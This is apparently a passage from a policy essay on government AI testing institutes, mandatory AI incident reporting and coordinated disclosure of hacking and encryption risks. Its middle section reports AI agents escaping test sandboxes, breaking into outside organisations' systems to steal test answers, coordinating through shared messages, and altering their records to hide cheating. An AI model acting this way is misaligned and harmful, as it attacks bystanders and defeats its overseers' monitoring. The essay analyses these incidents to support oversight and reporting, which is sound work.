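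Money alone wouldn't give CAISI much influence. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June, and that officials briefed Fall on what the model could do. But the tests apparently had little effect on the decision, even though CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Companies and other agencies don't have to act on CAISI's findings.

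### Closer to the White House

Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI in about April 2026, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story from The Information, a technology news site. By 12 October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals.

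Critics worry that the White House could change or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Cairncross's role makes this worry more serious, because he helped order the halt in publishing and, under the October plan, would be one of the people CAISI's senior staff report to. His office also refused to release records about the secret testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This shows that he favours secrecy, but not that he has changed any finding.

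The move can also be read more favourably. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the administration's decisions about AI. Others told the Associated Press that the move could make CAISI more prominent and bring it more money. The events of June support this view, since CAISI had tested the model in question but hardly influenced what happened to it. Its staff might have had more influence if they had worked closer to the people debating export controls.

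Both readings could be right, because the move could give CAISI more influence inside government while giving outsiders less reason to trust its conclusions. Publishing the results would reduce that problem. The Associated Press compared CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. Engineers could use that data to challenge a good rating for a dangerous car, but only insiders would know if a White House official persuaded CAISI to soften an unpublished report on an AI model.

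### The dispute over AISI's access

While CAISI was publishing less, AISI lost early access to some American models. In September 2026, Anthropic didn't give AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) called the reported loss of access to these models the second blow to AISI that month.

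Politico reported on 24 September that this was because the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from Cairncross's office and that a British official confirmed Politico's story the next day. A senior American official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. "Because they're American companies", the official added, "and this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out."

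It's hard to tell how long that policy had actually been in force. Transformer reported in July that Anthropic's safety document for Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 both listed several weaknesses found by AISI. Either the administration hadn't applied the policy to those models, or American officials had tested them first and left AISI enough time to run its own tests.

The effect of the request depends on whether AISI can test the model before launch. If AISI tests after the US testers but before the launch, it loses only a few weeks. If the company launches as soon as the US tests end, AISI can study only the released version, and any weaknesses it reports will be in a model that customers and attackers already have. Mythos 5.1 was a harder case because the company had limited even the released version to American organisations.

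Stan wrote that Anthropic appears to have complied with the request, though the company declined to comment to Politico. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so its response is less clear. The White House had only made a request, but after that summer's export controls, Anthropic had good reason not to test whether officials would insist.

*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, relays a report in Britain's Telegraph newspaper on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. Developers could again give AISI early access to their models without coming into conflict with the administration, the Telegraph reported. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters. If the Telegraph was right, the companies may share their models with AISI but don't have to, as was the case before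 September.

### What a second government's tests add

AISI can catch flaws that CAISI misses. Suppose each institute has a 60% chance of finding any given flaw. CAISI alone would miss 40% of flaws, while the two working independently would miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). In practice the benefit would be smaller, because the institutes share methods and may overlook the same flaws.

Two teams can also estimate how many flaws neither has found, provided they work separately and then compare their lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. If CAISI found 10 flaws and AISI found 8, and 4 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The teams would have found 14 different flaws, leaving about 6 undiscovered. Such a figure would have helped outsiders judge how many attacks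 on ChatGPT Agent remained after AISI's tests. The estimate would be too low if both teams mostly found the easy flaws, but still better than no estimate.

Replication also makes each government's results more believable. CAISI's conclusions about Chinese models could look like advertising for American ones, particularly when the commerce secretary announces them. AISI has tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 for hacking ability with its own tasks and simulated networks. The British government has less reason to flatter American companies, so agreement between the two institutes would be fairly strong evidence. If they disagreed by a lot, readers would have reason to be careful with both.

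A second government may also be willing to publish what the first withholds. Transformer found no weaknesses credited to CAISI in the safety documents that listed AISI's discoveries. CAISI may have found none, or the companies may not have published what it found. Either way, readers of those documents learned about weaknesses found by government testers only because AISI had taken part.

AISI can also afford to do more work than CAISI. Bloomberg called AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, while CAISI has a fraction of its budget and no permanent director. The US administration will have to rely more heavily on CAISI if it denies AISI access to unreleased models.

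### What they cost

Every organisation that gets a model before release is another place it could be stolen from and adds more people who could leak it. The danger is greatest with a version that has its safeguards switched off, which government testers often want.

The American official worried about who could use a powerful hacking model first. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, as interim director. These links help AISI understand real attacks, but they also mean that British spies could take an interest in a model given to AISI for safety testing. Britain is a close American ally, so the risk seems modest, and conditions on how AISI may use the model could reduce it further. The same worry applies to the NSA, which would also have access.

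If American officials used their full 30 days and AISI then took the European code's 20 working days, testing would last about 58 days. If both started at the same time, they could finish in 30 days. A company facing the longer wait might release the model without AISI's tests.

Testing at the same time would end the American head start, but a shorter head start might be enough. US officials could spend the first week looking for urgent dangers to American systems, and AISI could then join them. If AISI had 20 working days, testing would take about five weeks in total. Both teams could use a copy of the model on the developer's servers, so neither would need to hold the weights. CAISI and AISI already have an agreement to share research and testing.

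## What companies told governments after their AI agents broke into other systems

CAISI and AISI mostly test models that a company sells or is about to sell. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the best-known AI break-in of 2026.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the usual safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, a set of computers with no open route to the internet. The models, working as agents, got out. Without being told to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for test answers that might be stored there. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during its own hacking tests.

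### When each company noticed, and whom it told

These dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Those for a later incident at the State Department come from Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026).

| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: three organisations | Anthropic: State Department |
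|---|---|---|---|
| It happened | 11–13 July | Earliest in April | May and August |
| The company noticed | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 23–24 July | By 8 October |
| It told the victim | 20 July | 27 July, except one it couldn't reach | 8 October |
| It told government | Within days; exact date unclear | Its account mentions no notice | 8 October |
| It told the public | 21 July | 30 July | 9 October, without naming the systems |
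| Who found it first | Hugging Face | Anthropic | Apparently Anthropic |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July cases quickly once they understood what had happened, but they took much longer to notice them. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident, and it started looking only because OpenAI had published its own. Even a very short reporting deadline wouldn't have made the incidents public sooner, because the deadline would apply only after a company noticed an incident.

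Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem early. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had seen some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a hacking test, but they advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They shut the server down, made repairs and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

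OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. Agents had been leaving each other messages for weeks, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't grasped how much this mattered.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen login details and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already stopped the break-in by then.

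It's harder to establish when OpenAI told the US government. Hugging Face said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The National (2026), but the FBI wouldn't tell the newspaper whether OpenAI had done the same. Reuters' sources said OpenAI didn't notice what its agent had done until after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI said Reuters' reporting contained inaccuracies but didn't specify them, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The dates OpenAI later published are consistent with the sources' main claim.

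An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A White House official told Rozen of Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had also been briefed by 23 July. But OpenAI's detailed account of its response doesn't mention any government agency, though it covers the company's dealings with Hugging Face, outside experts and a software supplier.

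### Incidents that came out later

Anthropic's July disclosure covered three organisations. Unlike Hugging Face, the two that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. If Anthropic hadn't reviewed its records, the company might never have found out.

On 10 September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found a fourth case of a model getting into outside systems without authorisation. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model hadn't compromised any of the department's systems. Nineteen of the applications dated from August,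 after Anthropic had publicly promised to monitor its tests more closely.

Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its agents, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The same article describes a Reuters report linking OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI hadn't disclosed that case before the press found it, so the companies' announcements may be incomplete.

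### What earlier tests had shown

AISI, a government tester, had already found that models cheated in all of its hacking tests, and its results showed that models could carry out long attacks. OpenAI cited AISI's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and wrote that the incident implied that these "theoretical capabilities" apply in real-world settings. Developers had evidence too. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated system and send a message. KQED reported that it did so and then went further than asked.

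There had been no evidence that a model would combine these and attack a bystander for a test score. Tests on a simulated network can't easily provide that evidence, because the network has no bystanders. Testers had also mostly examined one agent at a time. Mission Local, citing an outside review, reported that about 1,200 agents found the shared messages and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

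Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found break-ins in six of them, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who ran 1,000 trials would have only about a 4% chance of seeing a single one, and would need roughly 70,000 trials to have a 95% chance. (This is a rough guide, because the six runs came from just three test scenarios and a different scenario might produce break-ins far more often.)

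Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, so they mistook real companies for part of the exercise. This defence is fair for some of what happened, and one research model did stop once it concluded that its target was real. But in all four runs of the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and continued.

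Anthropic later tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated version of one of the incidents. They did harmful things substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates Anthropic called concerning. Whenever they did so, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The test therefore doesn't show what they would do if they mistook a real company's systems for a simulation.

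Ordinary customers face less of this danger. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same hacking test. But developers often run research models without those protections. Officials could have tested every model OpenAI planned to sell and never seen the one that did most of the hacking.

### The reporting duties that applied

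At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency services office said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, pointed out that three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, which doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it.

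KQED interpreted this exception as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. The wording supports their reading, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, OpenAI said its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their records so that the evaluator wouldn't realise they had cheated. The case for deception is therefore stronger than it looked before the 15-day deadline passed. But the law also requires the deception to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and stealing test answers is far less serious than a catastrophe as the law defines it. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company may need a full investigation to learn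 whether these conditions apply, although a report is meant to start that investigation.

New York's law isn't yet in force, and it defines incidents the same way California's does. OpenAI did notify the European Union. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Congress hadn't passed a law on what counts as an AI incident, how companies should report incidents or who should investigate them. The White House's unpublished testing framework didn't contain a public reporting standard either.

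The public might have learned little even from a report to California. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state can't release the contents of these reports under public records requests, although it will share them with the governor and legislators, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the state's emergency services office will publish a report about the incidents it learns of. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

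Most of what the public knows therefore comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI disclosed a lot in its technical report, including embarrassing decisions such as letting the June test continue. But it also set the limits when it asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the models behaved. According to Mission Local, the groups could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May, and they agreed not to investigate the company's security failures or how well it had responded. Readers still have to rely on OpenAI for what its staff knew and when. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, which could eventually provide a second account.

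### The White House makes reporting mandatory

On 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the White House was imposing a reporting requirement. The article linked the requirement to Anthropic's disclosure of incidents involving government systems. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force led by the director of national intelligence, announced it in a statement to Axios.

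All AI companies must now disclose security incidents involving their models and fix the problems, according to Aydogan's summary. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a summary from a news aggregator, says companies must report immediately to federal agencies, but it doesn't give a deadline in hours or name an office. The requirement presumably covers much milder events than California's law does, since an incident involving a few unprocessed visa forms helped prompt it.

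The statement probably isn't binding. It didn't specify penalties or a means of enforcement, and Congress hasn't passed an incident-reporting law for the task force to enforce. The government might find it hard to punish a company just for not reporting an incident, but the company would still be taking a risk, because the administration had used export controls in June to force Anthropic's models off the market. The September accord, which some of the same companies had signed ten days earlier, didn't require them to report incidents to the government.

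In November the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article by the software company Emergent. That would give companies a reason to report incidents. But the task force only urged other agencies to do this, and a federal agency's leniency wouldn't stop a victim from suing or California's attorney general from bringing a case.

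### How pilots report their mistakes

American aviation faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Another airline's pilots had almost made the same mistake six weeks earlier. They told their company, which warned its other pilots but had no good way to warn the rest of the industry. Anthropic was luckier in 2026, because OpenAI's incident became public and prompted Anthropic to check its own records.

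The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust it because the agency can suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over receiving the reports, and it still does so through its Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who sees or makes a mistake sends NASA a report. Analysts read it, call the person if they need more detail, and remove names and other identifying facts. NASA adds many of these reports to a public database and sends alerts about urgent hazards. It stamps the date on the part of the form that identifies the sender and returns that part as proof that the sender filed a report.

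That proof is valuable if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. The agency will normally still record the violation but waive the penalty, as long as the person reported it within ten days, hadn't broken the rules on purpose and had no violations in the previous five years. The FAA has also agreed not to use the reports themselves to punish people, and having a neutral recipient removes much of the fear of reporting. So a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude risks almost nothing by reporting it and gains some protection in case a controller noticed.

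NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and can use them to spot a confusing runway sign or a badly worded procedure before it causes a crash. Because people choose whether to report, NASA may not hear about most mistakes and can't calculate an error rate from the reports.

### Where the comparison fails

Removing names from a report protects frontier developers less than it protects pilots, because there are only a handful of developers and hundreds of thousands of pilots. If a report described an unreleased model escaping from a hacking test, readers could narrow the source to a few companies even without names. Arnold and Llerena suggested letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, which would help but would also remove details that other developers need to check their own systems.

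The aviation system's confidentiality and waiver also exclude accidents and crimes, the events that matter most here. Breaking into another company's computers can be a crime, and it's unsettled who, if anyone, is criminally responsible when an agent does it without instructions. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to say as little as possible. AI incidents can also involve secrets, such as an unrepaired flaw in widely used software or a skill that a foreign government would like to copy, so a public database like NASA's would have to leave out much of the useful material.

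Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, whether or not anyone has sent NASA a report. Separating accidents from near misses would also suit AI. Companies would have to report break-ins that affect someone else, and a protected channel would collect reports of near misses. The White House has so far asked companies to report to the government itself, which can also punish them.

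NASA receives its reports from individuals, and AI companies have thousands of employees who could file similar ones. An engineer at OpenAI who saw agents reaching the internet in May could have reported it to a neutral body about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, without waiting for the company to decide that an incident had occurred. Colleagues might still have guessed who sent the report, so the engineer would have needed legal protection as well as confidentiality.

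## Hacking and encryption risks reported to government first

OpenAI and Anthropic reported the break-ins of 2026 after their agents had already reached other organisations' systems. Developers sometimes discover a danger before it harms anyone, and must then decide whom to tell first. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model so good at hacking that the company let only selected organisations use it. In December, after months of private talks with the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

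### How researchers disclose software flaws

Security researchers face the same decision whenever they find a flaw in, say, a web browser. If they publish it immediately, criminals can use it before anyone has a repair. If they keep quiet, users remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. Most researchers therefore follow a routine called coordinated disclosure:

1. The finder privately tells whoever maintains the software. If the flaw affects many companies' products, the finder may go to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts them all.
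2. The maintainer reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The maintainer writes and tests a repair, or patch. The finder stays silent until an agreed date, often 90 days after the report.
4. The maintainer releases the patch with a public notice, usually with an entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).
5. Users install the patch, and the finder can publish the details for others to check.

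The date gives the maintainer a reason to hurry, because the finder may publish even if there is no patch.

### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model had autonomously found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it could combine several flaws into one attack.

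Coordinated disclosure deals with known flaws, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview could keep finding new ones, so Anthropic restricted access to the model itself. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing, which gave a few major technology companies access so they could repair their software before criminals had an equally capable tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for this use. Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported on their experience with the model, and AISI also tested it.

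The public heard about Mythos Preview on the day the partners got it, but couldn't try it. Anthropic, not government officials, chose the partners. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reports that until July, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves which companies and agencies could use their most powerful models, and often included major customers.

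A company can also benefit from announcing that its product is too dangerous to sell. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who suspected the claims were overhyped and objected that "you can't evaluate it yourself".

### What outsiders could check

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tests Anthropic's claims against the public evidence. It separates two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. One is finding flaws, such as a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory. The other is exploiting them, for instance by working out what to send the program so that it runs the attacker's commands.

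Epoch AI measured exploitation by combining about 15 hacking benchmarks into an index and comparing Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen little difference between the two models. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was much better, but several of the older benchmarks were too easy to show the difference.

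AISI had access to the model and reached a similar conclusion. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

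The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Epoch AI had no suitable benchmark, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had added to the CVE catalogue. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

How strongly that supports Anthropic depends on how hard the companies were looking. If they had spent 3.6 times as much on searching with an older model, they might have found about as many flaws. Glasswing probably brought a large increase in spending, but the catalogue doesn't record what anyone spent.

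The partners' reports were mixed. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as an elite security researcher, although it found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks estimated that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but the estimate included OpenAI's models. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the AI tools the maintainers had used before.

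Epoch AI concluded that the model's gain in finding flaws was unclear. Its advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which would still save maintainers a lot of work.

Outsiders could therefore check half of Anthropic's claim fairly well, but the other half only poorly. Nobody without access to Mythos Preview could run a proper test, which would give it and an older model the same code and budget. Some of the evidence on exploitation also came from companies with a stake in the results. For example, Epoch AI used scores from Anthropic's own benchmark and couldn't confirm the details of a test by XBOW, a security company with early access.

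### The 2024 proposal for a clearinghouse

Glasswing resembled an idea that policy researchers had published two years earlier. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed adapting coordinated disclosure to dangerous abilities in AI models. "Dual-use" here means that an ability can be used for both attack and defence.

The proposal had three roles. Finders, such as developers and independent researchers, would report evidence of a dangerous ability. A coordinator in the US government would receive the reports and pass on the important ones. Defenders, mainly government agencies with expertise in the danger reported, would work out a response. The aim was to give defenders as much time as possible before the information became public.

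Suppose a developer finds before release that its model can break into the control systems of power stations. Under the proposal, the developer would tell the coordinator, who would alert the agencies responsible for energy and computer security. Those agencies could use the model to find weaknesses in real power stations and get them fixed. When Anthropic found a risk in April, it also did most of the coordinating, so organizations it hadn't chosen as partners had to wait.

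A dangerous ability is harder to report than a software flaw. A maintainer can usually reproduce and patch a flaw, but nobody can patch every system a model might attack. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed also thought existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. Companies afraid of penalties might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while companies unsure of their legal protection might report too little. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wanted developers and agencies to agree on common terms and a way to rank reports by urgency. They also asked Congress to choose the coordinator and strengthen the reporting requirements.

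### The clearinghouse of July 2026

Congress didn't do so, but President Trump ordered something narrower. In Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, he gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could join voluntarily.

The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches. Many companies have models that can search for flaws, and without coordination, ten of them might scan the same popular program and send its maintainers the same report while nobody checked the software in a water pump. Screening out false alarms would also help the volunteers who maintain libraries like curl.

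| | Ordinary software disclosure | The 2024 proposal | The 2026 clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a report | A flaw in a program | A dangerous ability of a model | A flaw in a program |
| Coordinator | The maintainer, or a body such as CERT | A government office chosen by Congress | The Treasury, with security agencies |
| Duty to report | Usually none for the finder | Mandatory for some, voluntary for others | None |
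| Remedy | A patch | Different for each danger | A patch |
| When the public learns | With the patch, or on the agreed date | After defenders have had time to respond | Not specified in the order |

The clearinghouse, like the order's classified benchmark, deals only with computer security. It is closer to ordinary software vulnerability disclosure, with the government as intermediary, than to what O'Brien and colleagues had in mind.

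The administration launched it in mid-July, about two weeks late, under the name Gold Eagle. An anonymous source told CNBC that it would also have the White House approve which companies could use new models. A White House official replied that all cooperation was voluntary and that developers alone decided when and how widely to release their models. If the source was right, the office that coordinates repairs also controls access to the best tools for finding flaws. That could speed up repairs, but it would give companies a strong reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

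### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

A software patch can't fix a flaw in the mathematics behind encryption. Websites and apps use cryptography to agree on secret keys and to prove who they are. Two of the most common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, so NIST has published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. Organisations had expected to have years to switch.

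On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of today's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses, which had always existed, didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both still moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

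The companies didn't name any algorithm or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also didn't say how much computing power an attack would need, which matters most for judging the danger. The best general attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or roughly 10 trillion years on a computer that does a billion billion steps per second. If someone found an attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers might call the curve broken, but the same computer would still need 40,000 years to run it. An attack that took 2⁸⁰ steps would need two weeks. Both of these faster attacks are hypothetical, and the companies published nothing that would help a reader tell which is closer to the truth.

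Government agencies and a few companies knew more, and knew it earlier:

| When | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | The NSA and CAISI | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption |
| By 3 December | Cloudflare and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Details that they couldn't pass on |
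| 2 December | The public | AI companies had made discoveries that affected some current cryptography |
| 3 December | The public | Britain considered the discovery new and valid |
| 5 December | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses with unreleased models |

The account of the summer comes from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which reported that the companies hadn't cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA was alarmed, partly because China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

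### Two American messages and a British one

In the first public announcements, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office jointly said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", and Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two positions, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

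Both statements can be true, because a weakness that nobody can exploit until 2030 is a small problem for most people and an urgent one for a spy agency. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A stolen bank password is worthless once the customer changes it, but exposing a secret agent's name may be dangerous even decades later. The American agencies could have explained this without revealing anything about the weaknesses.

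On 30 November, Anthropic had published separate research about the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers found it interesting but not a threat to cryptography in use. The research added to the confusion because many readers assumed the NSA was talking about it.

On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, was unrelated to what Anthropic had published, and concerned other algorithms that people use now (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't name the algorithms, but said he saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

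A second government's confirmation makes it much less likely that the NSA was exaggerating. But the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse didn't describe any independent test. Britain also kept its end-of-2030 deadline for moving the highest-priority systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish more than three years earlier. Perhaps the companies face greater danger from spies or have less old equipment to replace, but a hospital or bank choosing its own date couldn't tell why their dates differ from Britain's.

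### Guesswork and the price of bitcoin

Experts soon began to guess what the officials had left out, and Tsai (2026) collected several of their comments in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA had told its contractors to remove and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might be fine for now. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had received a private briefing and advised people to assume that both were affected. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the Financial Times reported that the researchers hadn't broken RSA-2048, a common form of RSA.

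Investors also had to guess. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to prove that a coin's owner has agreed to spend it. On 3 December its price fell about 13%, to as low as $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed much of the selling to the NSA's warning. Two days later, the price was below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November (Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026)).

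The warning didn't cause all of the month's loss, because more than half of it came before the fall on 3 December. These figures imply that bitcoin's price was around $82,000 on 4 November and $58,000 just before that fall. Rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher were circulating before the NSA spoke and may explain the earlier loss, but bitcoin may have been falling for other reasons.

The Rupture Brief reported that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the companies' joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Investors had learned who found the weaknesses, but they still did not know whether bitcoin had one.

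### Who should know first

Private warnings do the most good when the people who receive them can protect many other people. If Cloudflare changes the encryption it uses for its customers' websites, visitors to those sites benefit without doing anything. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it too. The same reasoning supported giving Mythos Preview to Mozilla, whose repairs reach everyone who uses the Firefox browser.

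The case is weaker when the recipient mainly uses the information for its own benefit. Anyone who knew about the encryption weaknesses in the summer could have sold bitcoin before the price halved. There is no evidence that anyone did, but the number of people who had such valuable information is a reason to keep the period of secrecy short.

The NSA's double role in spying and defence creates a more serious conflict of interest, because the agency can benefit from a weakness for as long as other countries use the affected encryption. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security specialist, asked whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal flaws it knows about, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy. The NSA deserves some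 credit for publicly urging people to replace the weak encryption, and for doing so sooner than the companies expected.

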